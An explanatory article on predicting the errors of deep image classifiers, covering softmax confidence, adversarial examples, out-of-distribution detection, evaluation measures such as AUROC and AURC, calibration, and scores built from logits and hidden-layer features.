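# Predicting when a deep neural network will be wrong: introspection and adversarial examples

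## What it means to predict a network's errors

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps, adjusting them until the answers fit a large set of examples. Researchers trying to predict networks' errors have most often studied image classifiers, which take in pixels and return the name of an object. An ordinary classifier always returns one of the names on its list, even for a blank wall or television static, along with a percentage that people tend to read as its certainty. That percentage is often high even when the answer is wrong.

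Error prediction means estimating, before anyone has checked, whether each of a network's answers is wrong, meaning that its label differs from the true one. An error predictor is any function that gives each prediction a score, meant to be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a network labels correctly its scope. Two networks trained on the same images will probably have different scopes, so a perfect error predictor for one would be imperfect for the other. The obvious candidate for the score is the network's own percentage, and how that percentage is produced explains much of why it falls short.

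### From pixels to a percentage

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained a network small enough to describe in full. It classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

A layer is one step of the computation. The first layer here has 100 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve. The 100 numbers that result are the layer's activations for that image. A second layer of 100 units does the same to those activations, and a final step combines its output into ten raw scores, one for each digit. The raw scores are the logits. In symbols:

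h₁ = T(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = T(W₂h₁ + b₂)

z = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here W stands for the weights, b for the constants, T for the curve, h for the activations and z for the logits. Classifiers for photographs have many more layers, and many of them are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records the filter's response at each position. These classifiers still compute activations from the pixels and logits from the activations.

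The last step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The function that does this is softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The digit with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and people call that probability the network's confidence. After training, this network got every training image right and 164 of the 10,000 test images wrong (1.64%).

Because the exponential in softmax grows so fast, a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. A class that is 3 points ahead of another is about twenty times as probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this for many of the high probabilities on wrong answers. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 20, 17 and 15 give the top class the same probability as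 logits of 5, 2 and 0, about 95%. The probabilities therefore don't show whether the scores were high or low overall, which might have been a useful warning.

### Three situations, one confidence

People ask this one percentage to cover at least three situations, and they differ in cause.

The simplest kind of error is an ordinary mistake on familiar data. Guérin and colleagues show an unmodified test photograph of a frog that their classifier labels a ship. The photograph is ordinary and comes from the same collection as the training images. The classifier gets about 6% of that test set wrong. Networks can make such mistakes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a digit classifier much like the one above, with a test error of 1.69%, and its average confidence on the digits it misclassified was 86%.

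In the next situation the input comes from somewhere else. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it meets in use. It has two forms that are worth keeping apart. In new-class shift, the right label is not on the network's list, so every answer is an error. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed their digit classifier typeface letters, its average confidence was 92%; on pure random noise it was 91%. Both figures are higher than the 86% for misread digits. (Correct answers tended to score higher still, so the percentage keeps some value for ranking predictions, even though nobody should take it at face value.)

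In covariate shift, the input looks different but the right label is still one the network knows, so the network can still get an unfamiliar input right. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. At factor four, the network still classified a washed-out cat correctly. There is no obvious brightness at which images start to count as "outside the training data". At factor two they are visibly different, but the network still gets most of them right. In a more extreme case, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person can hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

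An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the network's prediction changes. Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs and gave a method for making them. They start with an image x that the network labels correctly, choose a wrong label l, and search for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they use a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l, which falls as that label becomes more probable.

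For the small digit network, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors. The errors therefore come from the direction of the change rather than its size, and random sampling around an image almost never finds a bad direction. Some of the altered images also fooled classifiers they were not made for, including 28.9% that fooled a much simpler classifier with no hidden layers and 6.6% that fooled a somewhat larger one. The same happens with photographs. Li's *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics* shows a giant panda that a network labels correctly with 99.32% confidence. Adding a faint pattern makes the network label it a goldfish with 95.15% confidence, and adding a different faint pattern makes it label the panda a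 shark with 93.89% confidence. More than a decade after the discovery, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the phenomenon in nearly the original terms, as a natural-looking input a very small distance from a real one for which the network gives a wrong output.

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, sort errors into these same three kinds and stress that neither unfamiliarity nor tampering determines whether an answer is wrong. Networks misclassify some familiar images and classify some unfamiliar ones correctly, and some attacks fail to change the label.

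Much research has gone into a related task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is to decide whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues showed this by simulating a detector that rejects every outside image and accepts every image from the ordinary test set. In the most favourable case, all the outside images belonged to new classes, so the network was certain to misclassify them. The detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of those 18 experiments, because it accepted ordinary test images that the network had misclassified, such as a frog labelled as a ship. When the outside images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of known classes, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified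 correctly.

Many real OOD detectors use a classifier's activations or logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that they therefore detect atypical activations or unconfident predictions, rather than determine where an input came from. This objection matters less for predicting errors, since an unconfident prediction is more relevant to whether the network is wrong than the input's origin is. A third, related task is to build networks that cope with unfamiliar inputs. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from detection, with very different methods.

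### What introspection means

In error prediction, introspection means judging a network's output from its internal quantities, such as its logits, activations or gradients (the rates at which its scores change as the input or the weights change), rather than from the input alone. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, apply the term to a method that uses the logits of a trained classifier. They use logits because softmax normalisation discards the logits' absolute level.

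That discarded level can carry information. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, counted how many categories received a logit above 20 in a network that classifies photographs. Normal images averaged about one such category and adversarial images 0.01, so the evidence for the winning label was much weaker in the adversarial images. Softmax still gave that label more than 90%, because the scores of all the other categories had fallen even further.

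Some researchers use "introspection" more broadly. In robotics, *Introspective Perception* (2016) applies it to a system that predicts a vision module's failures directly from raw sensor data, and argues that this works better than relying on a classifier's own uncertainty. Such a system may predict errors well, but it does not examine the internals of the network whose errors it predicts.

The more serious confusion is with language models, where "introspection" usually refers to a model's reports about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern of a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Lindsey counts such a report as introspection only if it is accurate, it depends causally on the internal state, this dependence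 does not run through the model's earlier output, and the model registered the state internally before describing it. The experiments offer only indirect evidence on the last condition. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under favourable settings, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the evidence shows even that much. In their version of the injection test, four open models often misidentified a suggestive prompt as an injection, which suggests a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In another popular test, where a model must predict labels derived from its own activations, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on such privileged access as mixed.

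Error prediction does not depend on how that dispute ends, because a separate program reads the activations and produces a score. The network does not need to know or report anything about itself. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that software that reads a text's sentiment from a model's hidden activations does not show that the model introspects. By their standard, most of what the error-prediction literature calls introspection would not count as introspection.

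Predicting an error also does not require explaining a decision. In 2017 a different group at Oregon State University received $6.5 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop programs that can explain to people how they reached their decisions. China Daily's *US professors working on key AI project* (2017) quotes the group's leader, Alan Fern, on translating a network's decisions "into sentences and visualizations". An error predictor only has to give its user a number. An explanation can make clear why a network identified a ship without showing whether a ship was there.

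### Fuxin Li's project at Oregon State

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, chose 37 teams to fund from almost 300 proposals. One was Fuxin Li's, which received $121,642 for a project titled *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the total for all teams at about $7 million over three years, from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, with most projects due to start by September. The grant record of the same title as Li's project lists Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology, but the published work came from Oregon State University.

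The proposal had two aims. One was to explain why and when a deep convolutional network can be trained successfully without overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The other was to attach a confidence estimate to each prediction, as a safeguard when the network is in use. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, the first year was spent mainly on the confidence estimates.

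The motive for predicting errors was practical. In *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (Marquart, 2017), Li describes a robot whose vision system reports an object where there is a wall. The robot goes to fetch the object and hits the wall. If it had received a low score along with the false report, it could have held back. Marquart also cites a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, in which the car's system failed on a brightly lit truck across the highway. Marquart calls the truck an adversarial example, but it doesn't meet the definition above, since nobody is said to have altered the scene to deceive the car. It looks more like an unfamiliar input.

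Li proposed estimating confidence by measuring how far an input lies from the region where the network works. A digit image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all points in that space look like static. The images that look like digits lie on a thin, curved sheet (a submanifold). The training examples cover only this sheet, so the network is extrapolating when an input is far from it. In the slides, Li recommends finding the boundary of the training distribution and refusing to work beyond it. The usual alternative was to add adversarial examples to the training set and retrain, but Li objects that this never ends. Kumar reports the reasoning that the space of adversarial inputs is far larger than that of normal ones, and sampling it properly would take an exponential number of examples.

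The distance is hard to measure. Li and Li concede that almost everything looks like extrapolation in a space of thousands of dimensions, because any data set is sparse there. Even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images enclose. Li and Li therefore took measurements from the network's intermediate layers instead of the pixels, since the learned filters in those layers reduce the number of dimensions that matter. They first used these measurements to build a detector of adversarial images.

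Such a detector covers only part of what the grant's title promised. Li and Li write the expected error of a prediction as a sum:

P(normal) × P(wrong, if normal) + P(adversarial) × (error rate on adversarial inputs)

Their detector estimates the probability that an image is normal. Estimating the probability that the network is wrong about a normal image, such as the frog, requires a separate method.

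## Measuring an error predictor, and the baseline it must beat

A detector of adversarial images and a predictor of errors both score each input, but the scores are checked against different labels, so a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for the other. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish two labels that researchers use. The failure label is 1 if the network's prediction differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The outlier label is 1 if the input comes from outside the training distribution and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the network predicts.

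### Failures and outliers

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. People can argue over whether an ape of a breed missing from the training images is an outlier, but once the classifier has answered, it is clear whether the answer is wrong. An ordinary bear labelled an ape, like the frog labelled a ship, is a failure but not an outlier, so a test based on outlier labels counts a method as correct when it accepts the wrong label.

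Jaeger and colleagues complain that papers on OOD detection often cite the danger of silent mistakes, then measure only how well a method separates one data set from another. They argue that if there is a classifier and the purpose is to catch its mistakes, researchers should score the method on those mistakes. They exempt work that has no classifier, such as searching unlabelled data for anomalies. The argument is hard to fault. It shows that success on outlier labels is weak evidence that OOD scores are useful for predicting errors, but not that the scores are useless for that purpose.

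When they test on images of new classes, however, they leave out the images of familiar classes that the classifier got wrong, to keep the test focused on new classes. The result therefore covers only some of the classifier's errors.

The choice of label can reverse a comparison. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had standard training and the other had CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at recognising handwritten digits as outsiders, but worse at detecting its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. They therefore propose one score for detecting outsiders and another for detecting mistakes, each with its own threshold. Their joint measure counts every accepted outsider as an error, and the version with standard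 training did better on it. They choose the thresholds that give the best result on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, which somewhat favours the two-score approach.

### Five predictions scored by hand

Suppose a network labels five images with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and its second and fifth answers are wrong.

The most common measure of an error predictor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, three correct predictions and two wrong ones make six pairs. All three correct predictions score above the wrong one at 0.60, but only the one at 0.99 scores above the wrong one at 0.95. The correct prediction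 scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Other measures start from what a user would do with the scores, which is to accept the predictions above some threshold and abstain on the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Lowering the threshold one prediction at a time gives:

| Accept down to | That prediction is | Coverage | Selective risk |
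|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20% | 0/1 = 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 0.80 | right | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The average of the last column, 0.297, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected error rate when coverage is chosen at random.

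An AURC of 0.30 is hard to judge without knowing how low it could have been. With the same two mistakes, the best ordering ranks the three correct answers first. Its selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract this minimum and call the remainder the excess AURC, which in this example is 0.297 − 0.130 = 0.167. For a large test set with error rate r, the minimum is very nearly r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For their CIFAR-100 classifier, which has an error rate of 29%, it is 0.048.

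We should not expect real predictors to reach that floor. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) breaks the gap into its causes, and poor ordering is only one of them. Another is that some images are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong, and nothing in the image shows when.

A newer measure changes what selective risk divides by. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones, and call the result the generalised risk. At 40% coverage in the table, the selective risk is 1/2 but the generalised risk is 1/5. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC, and they show that it depends on just two things, the AUROC and the accuracy a:

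AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The example has an accuracy of 0.6, so the AUGRC is (1/3 × 0.24) + 0.08 = 0.16. Lower is again better. The first term grows when more mistakes outrank correct answers, and the second grows when there are more mistakes.

### Where the measures disagree

Now suppose someone retrains the network to improve its confidence scores. The retraining leaves the five confidences unchanged but makes the network get the fourth image wrong too.

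| Measure | Original network | Retrained network | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | original |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.83 | retrained |
| Excess AURC | 0.167 | 0.100 | retrained |
| AURC | 0.297 | 0.387 | original |
| AUGRC | 0.16 | 0.22 | original |

The retrained network is worse, yet its AUROC is higher, because the new mistake has fairly low confidence and is easy to catch, which raises the average. Excess AURC also improves, because subtracting the floor removes most of the penalty for the extra mistake. Jaeger and colleagues describe the same problem. Many error predictors require changes to how the network is trained, so each one is scored on a different set of mistakes.

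AUROC and AURC ranked two methods in opposite orders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to score the classifier's predictions, had a higher AUROC than a simple average over randomly perturbed copies of the classifier. But averaging made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 0.067, against 0.073 for ConfidNet, while the difference on CIFAR-10 was too small to matter much.

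The opposite preference can also be reasonable. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay put. Model A is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on everything. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5 and model B has an AUROC of 1, but model A has the better (lower) AURC, 0.05 against about 0.23, and also the better AUGRC. An investor who can wait should take model B and act only on the predictions with 0.6 confidence, which are all correct, while one who has to act on every prediction should take model A.

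AURC also gives oddly heavy weight to mistakes at the very top of the ranking. A confident mistake stays among the accepted predictions at nearly every threshold, and at low coverage few others dilute it. In the five-image example, the mistake at 0.95 accounts for 0.257 of the total 0.297. In a test set of 10,000, a mistake ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one ranked in the middle, compared with twice as much to AUGRC.

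Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC, because a few of the first method's 446 mistakes were made with very high confidence. Many of the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring problems with the data set's labels. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six data sets. Traub's co-authors include Jaeger and two others who had recommended AURC in 2022.

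The field has not settled on a replacement. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report excess AURC first, to compare networks of different accuracy, and AUGRC second. But Galil and colleagues and Traub and colleagues object that excess AURC still varies with accuracy. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, try to correct this by dividing a network's excess AURC by that of a random score, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

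When error predictors are compared on the same classifier, accuracy is constant, so AUROC and AUGRC rank them in the same order and either will do. If the classifier changes, AUROC can mislead unless accuracy is reported beside it. For anyone who already knows what error rate they can tolerate, that point on the curve is more useful than an average. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than a small vision transformer, but its error rate doesn't fall below 5% at any coverage, while the transformer's does on the half of the images it is most confident about.

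### Calibration and ranking

All of these measures use only the order of the scores. Halve every confidence in the five-image example and none of them changes. Calibration is the separate requirement that the numbers themselves be true, so that of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

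ECE = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ| / N) × |accuracy(Bⱼ) − confidence(Bⱼ)|

Here N is the number of predictions and |Bⱼ| is the number in bin j. The stock-market models show that neither property implies the other. Model A has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not separate its mistakes from its correct predictions. Model B's confidence separates them perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.4.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough whenever a cut-off on the score decides which predictions to accept, because people can choose the cut-off on labelled data without reading the score as a probability. Calibration is needed when someone reads the score as a probability or weighs it against the harm an error would cause.

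The standard tool for calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T before softmax. The network becomes less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if T is below 1, but its predicted class stays the same. Findings differ on whether temperature scaling also improves the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot find that it improves calibration but does little for the ranking. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it usually raised AUROC too.

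With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing the temperature can't change how images rank by confidence. With more classes, it can. Suppose a six-class network gives one image logits of (2, 0, −20, −20, −20, −20) and another (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.80, but at T = 0.5 they are 0.982 and 0.988, which reverses their order. At T = 1, the second image's five weaker classes together take 0.20 of the probability, and a lower temperature reduces the weight of weaker classes.

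This fits a pattern in an earlier version of the Galil study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), where the networks whose AUROC improved tended to be those that calibration had given a temperature below 1, meaning they had been underconfident. Cattelan and Silva also point to underconfidence, which they suspect comes from training methods that soften the labels, for instance by labelling an image 90% cat rather than 100%. They also show that the result depends on what T is tuned for. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuning T to make the probabilities fit lowers their normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.35, while tuning it to improve the ranking lowers it to 0.20.

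### The maximum softmax probability

The score in all these comparisons is the network's ordinary confidence, the probability of its predicted class. Researchers call it the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the softmax response. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as the baseline for two tasks that they kept apart, detecting mistakes and detecting outsiders. For mistakes, they found:

| Data set | Test error | AUROC of MSP | Average confidence when wrong |
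|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

MSP ranks answers well despite the high confidence in mistakes because correct answers tend to score even higher. It also ranked well on text, reaching 0.96 for a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text and 0.82 for one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

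When mistakes are rare, an error predictor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real mistakes among the flagged predictions. For the digits it was 48%, far above the 1.7% from flagging at random, but about half of the alarms were still false on average.

Theory suggests MSP should do well. If the softmax probabilities were exactly the true probabilities of each class given the image, no other score could rank the predictions better, a result Cattelan and Silva trace to Chow's work of 1970. Real networks don't meet that condition, but standard training pushes them towards it. MSP also needs no extra computation, since the network already produces it. Ten years on, Shin and Kim still call it the canonical baseline, and Jaeger and colleagues found nothing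 that beat it consistently across familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Other scores from the output

Many alternatives use the same logits in a different way. Some of them pick up the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Compare two images in a three-class problem:

| Score | How to compute it | Logits (12, 2, 2) | Logits (6, −4, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest probability | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
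| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ (low means confident) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Logit margin | top logit minus the next | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum logit | top logit | 12 | 6 |
| Energy score | ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | 12.0 | 6.0 |

Softmax discards exactly one number per image. Cattelan and Silva note that taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits, minus a constant. That constant is ln Σ exp(zᵢ), the energy score. The maximum logit is the sum of the energy score and the logarithm of MSP, so it depends on both how far the top logit exceeds the others and the overall level of the logits.

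The overall level helped Li and Li tell adversarial images from normal ones, but it mostly doesn't reveal ordinary mistakes. Cattelan and Silva found that the maximum logit gave no worthwhile gain over MSP on any of 84 ImageNet classifiers. It worsened the normalised AURC from 0.18 to 0.34 on VGG16, an older network, and from 0.44 to 0.77 on EfficientNet-V2-XL. Shin and Kim likewise report that neither the maximum logit nor the energy score consistently beats MSP at predicting failures.

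The best score in Cattelan and Silva's study deliberately discards the level by subtracting the average logit, which gives the two images in the table identical logits. It then divides by a measure of the logits' overall size and takes the largest result. With one setting tuned on held-out images, this score cut the normalised AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL to 0.17. The network could then reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage, which it could not do at any coverage with MSP. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained noticeably from this kind of tuning. For the other 26, including VGG16, no method in the study improved meaningfully on plain MSP. MSP is therefore a very good baseline for some networks and a poor one for others, and a comparison on a single network can give either impression.

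Another approach is to average the probabilities from an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with less computation by running one network repeatedly and switching off a random selection of its units on each run. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs per image.

Several runs give a measure of disagreement as well as an average. If two runs both give 50% to cat and 50% to dog, they agree. If one gives 100% to cat and the other gives 100% to dog, they disagree, though the averages are the same. In theory, agreement on 50–50 points to an ambiguous image, while disagreement points to an image unlike the training data. Jaeger and colleagues looked for this pattern but found that the disagreement score had no special advantage on unfamiliar images.

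Plain averaging has a better record. Traub and colleagues found that averaging MSP over dropout runs improved AUGRC on five of six ordinary test sets, though some of the gain comes from better accuracy rather than better ranking. Rabanser and Papernot find that combining several networks improves the ranking more than recalibrating one does. Averaging takes more computing time because every prediction needs several passes, and a full ensemble also needs several rounds of training.

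Geifman and colleagues obtained extra predictions with less computation by saving copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier during training. They checked how well each copy's confidence ranked the test images. The final network was the best at ranking the low-confidence images but among the worst at ranking the high-confidence ones, where a copy from around the 130th pass through the training data did better. Their explanation is that the network learns the easy images early, and later training on the hard ones makes its confidence in the easy ones less reliable. Using earlier copies for the high-confidence images improved every confidence score they tried, including that of an ensemble.

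### A rounding fault in the baseline

Some apparent victories over MSP may have a duller explanation. Jaeger and colleagues were saving their networks' logits at 16-bit precision, to save disk space, when they saw the ranking performance of MSP drop sharply. They went back to the usual 32 bits and found that a good part of the damage was still there. It was worst for the vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, where it is right 98.8% of the time, the results were:

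| Precision | Predictions affected by rounding | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 0.949 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 0.859 |
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 0.693 |

The cause is that a computer stores a limited number of digits. At 32 bits, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the highest logit exceeds the second highest by about 17. Gaps of 18 and 30 then get the same score, although the mistakes may well be concentrated among the smaller gaps. This affects accurate, confident networks most, because many of their predictions are in that range. For the older convolutional network in the same study, going from 64 to 32 bits made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

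Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier published program for computing AURC added noise to the result by treating tied predictions as if they had an order.

Because 32 bits is the default, a published method that beats MSP on a vision transformer may have beaten only a rounded version of it. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. Converting is cleaner, since a temperature can itself change the order. Both remedies require the logits, because the lost order cannot be recovered from saved 32-bit probabilities.

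## Reading the hidden layers for signs of an error

MSP and the other output scores are computed from the logits. The layer that feeds the logits describes the image in more detail, often with several hundred activations, and these penultimate features may contain signs of an error that the class scores lack. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, has 768 penultimate features, so each image is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Images of the same class tend to gather in the same region. If a network labels an image as a cat but its point lies far from those of other cat images, the label looks doubtful. Several methods use the stored features of the training images to score how doubtful a label is, without further training.

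### Distance to a class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of each class's training images, which gives a mean μ_c for every class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how far images usually stray from their own class's mean and in which directions. For an image with penultimate features h, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is:

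d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The image's score is minus the smallest of these distances, so an image close to some class scores high.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where images commonly vary. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. An image 4 units from the cat mean in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 4²/1² = 16, while an image 4 units away in the second feature alone has a squared distance of 4²/2² = 4, because cats vary more in that feature.

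This distance is closely related to softmax. If each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, all the clouds have the same shape, and all classes are equally common, then softmax with logits −d_c/2 gives the true class probabilities exactly. Real networks seem to come fairly close to this. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own predictions.

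The differences between an image's distances to the classes therefore largely repeat the information in the logits. The distances also show how far the image is from all the classes overall. For example, this formula gives a 98% probability of cat to an image at squared distances of 2 from the cats and 10 from the dogs. It gives the same probability to an image at squared distances of 102 and 110, which resembles neither.

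The distance is therefore well suited to detecting foreign and altered images, which is what Lee and colleagues designed it for. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether each score could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.90 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.94. Adding distances from earlier layers and slightly adjusting each input raised the latter to 0.99. All three figures use outlier labels rather than failure labels, so they measure how well a score detects house numbers, not how well it predicts the network's errors.

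Even for detecting images of new classes, the Mahalanobis distance works much better on some networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many images of new classes also got through. The share was 31% on a version of ViT-B/16 trained with a recipe called augreg, and 58% on SwinV2-B, a more accurate transformer. They trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors, which in networks like SwinV2-B varies far more than it would if the features followed a Gaussian distribution. Images with short feature vectors then get small distances whatever they show, and a plain black image can pass as familiar because it produces little activation. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks.

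### Nearest neighbours and the Trust Score

Another way round the Gaussian assumption is to drop it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide the features by their length, u = h/‖h‖, and measure the distance to the k-th closest training image:

r_k = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The CIFAR-10 tests used the distance to the 50th neighbour, which keeps one odd training image from deciding the result. At the same 95% setting, this distance let through an average of 29% of images from five foreign collections, against 38% for Mahalanobis and 58% for MSP. It also varied less between collections than Mahalanobis, which ranged from 6% to 84%. The earlier *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares an image with its training neighbours at every layer, to check that the network's intermediate steps are consistent with its final label.

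The Mahalanobis score and Sun and colleagues' distance don't depend on which label the network chose. If the network labels an image a cat but the image's features lie among those of dogs, both scores are still good, because the features are close to those of a known class. This is harmless when detecting inputs unlike the training data, but it is a serious defect when predicting errors.

The Trust Score does use the label. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as a ratio:

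Trust Score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example, after an optional step that discards the most isolated examples in each class. Here are four images that a network has labelled as cats:

| Image | Distance to nearest cat | Distance to nearest non-cat | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
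| B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| D | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |

A score below 1, as for image B, means that the closest training example has a different label from the one the network chose. Images C and D get the same score even though D is ten times as far from the training examples as C, so the ratio doesn't capture overall distance from the training data, which the Mahalanobis distance does.

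Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the classes are spread out, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high enough and probably disagrees when it is low enough. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since even the best possible classifier gets some ambiguous images wrong.

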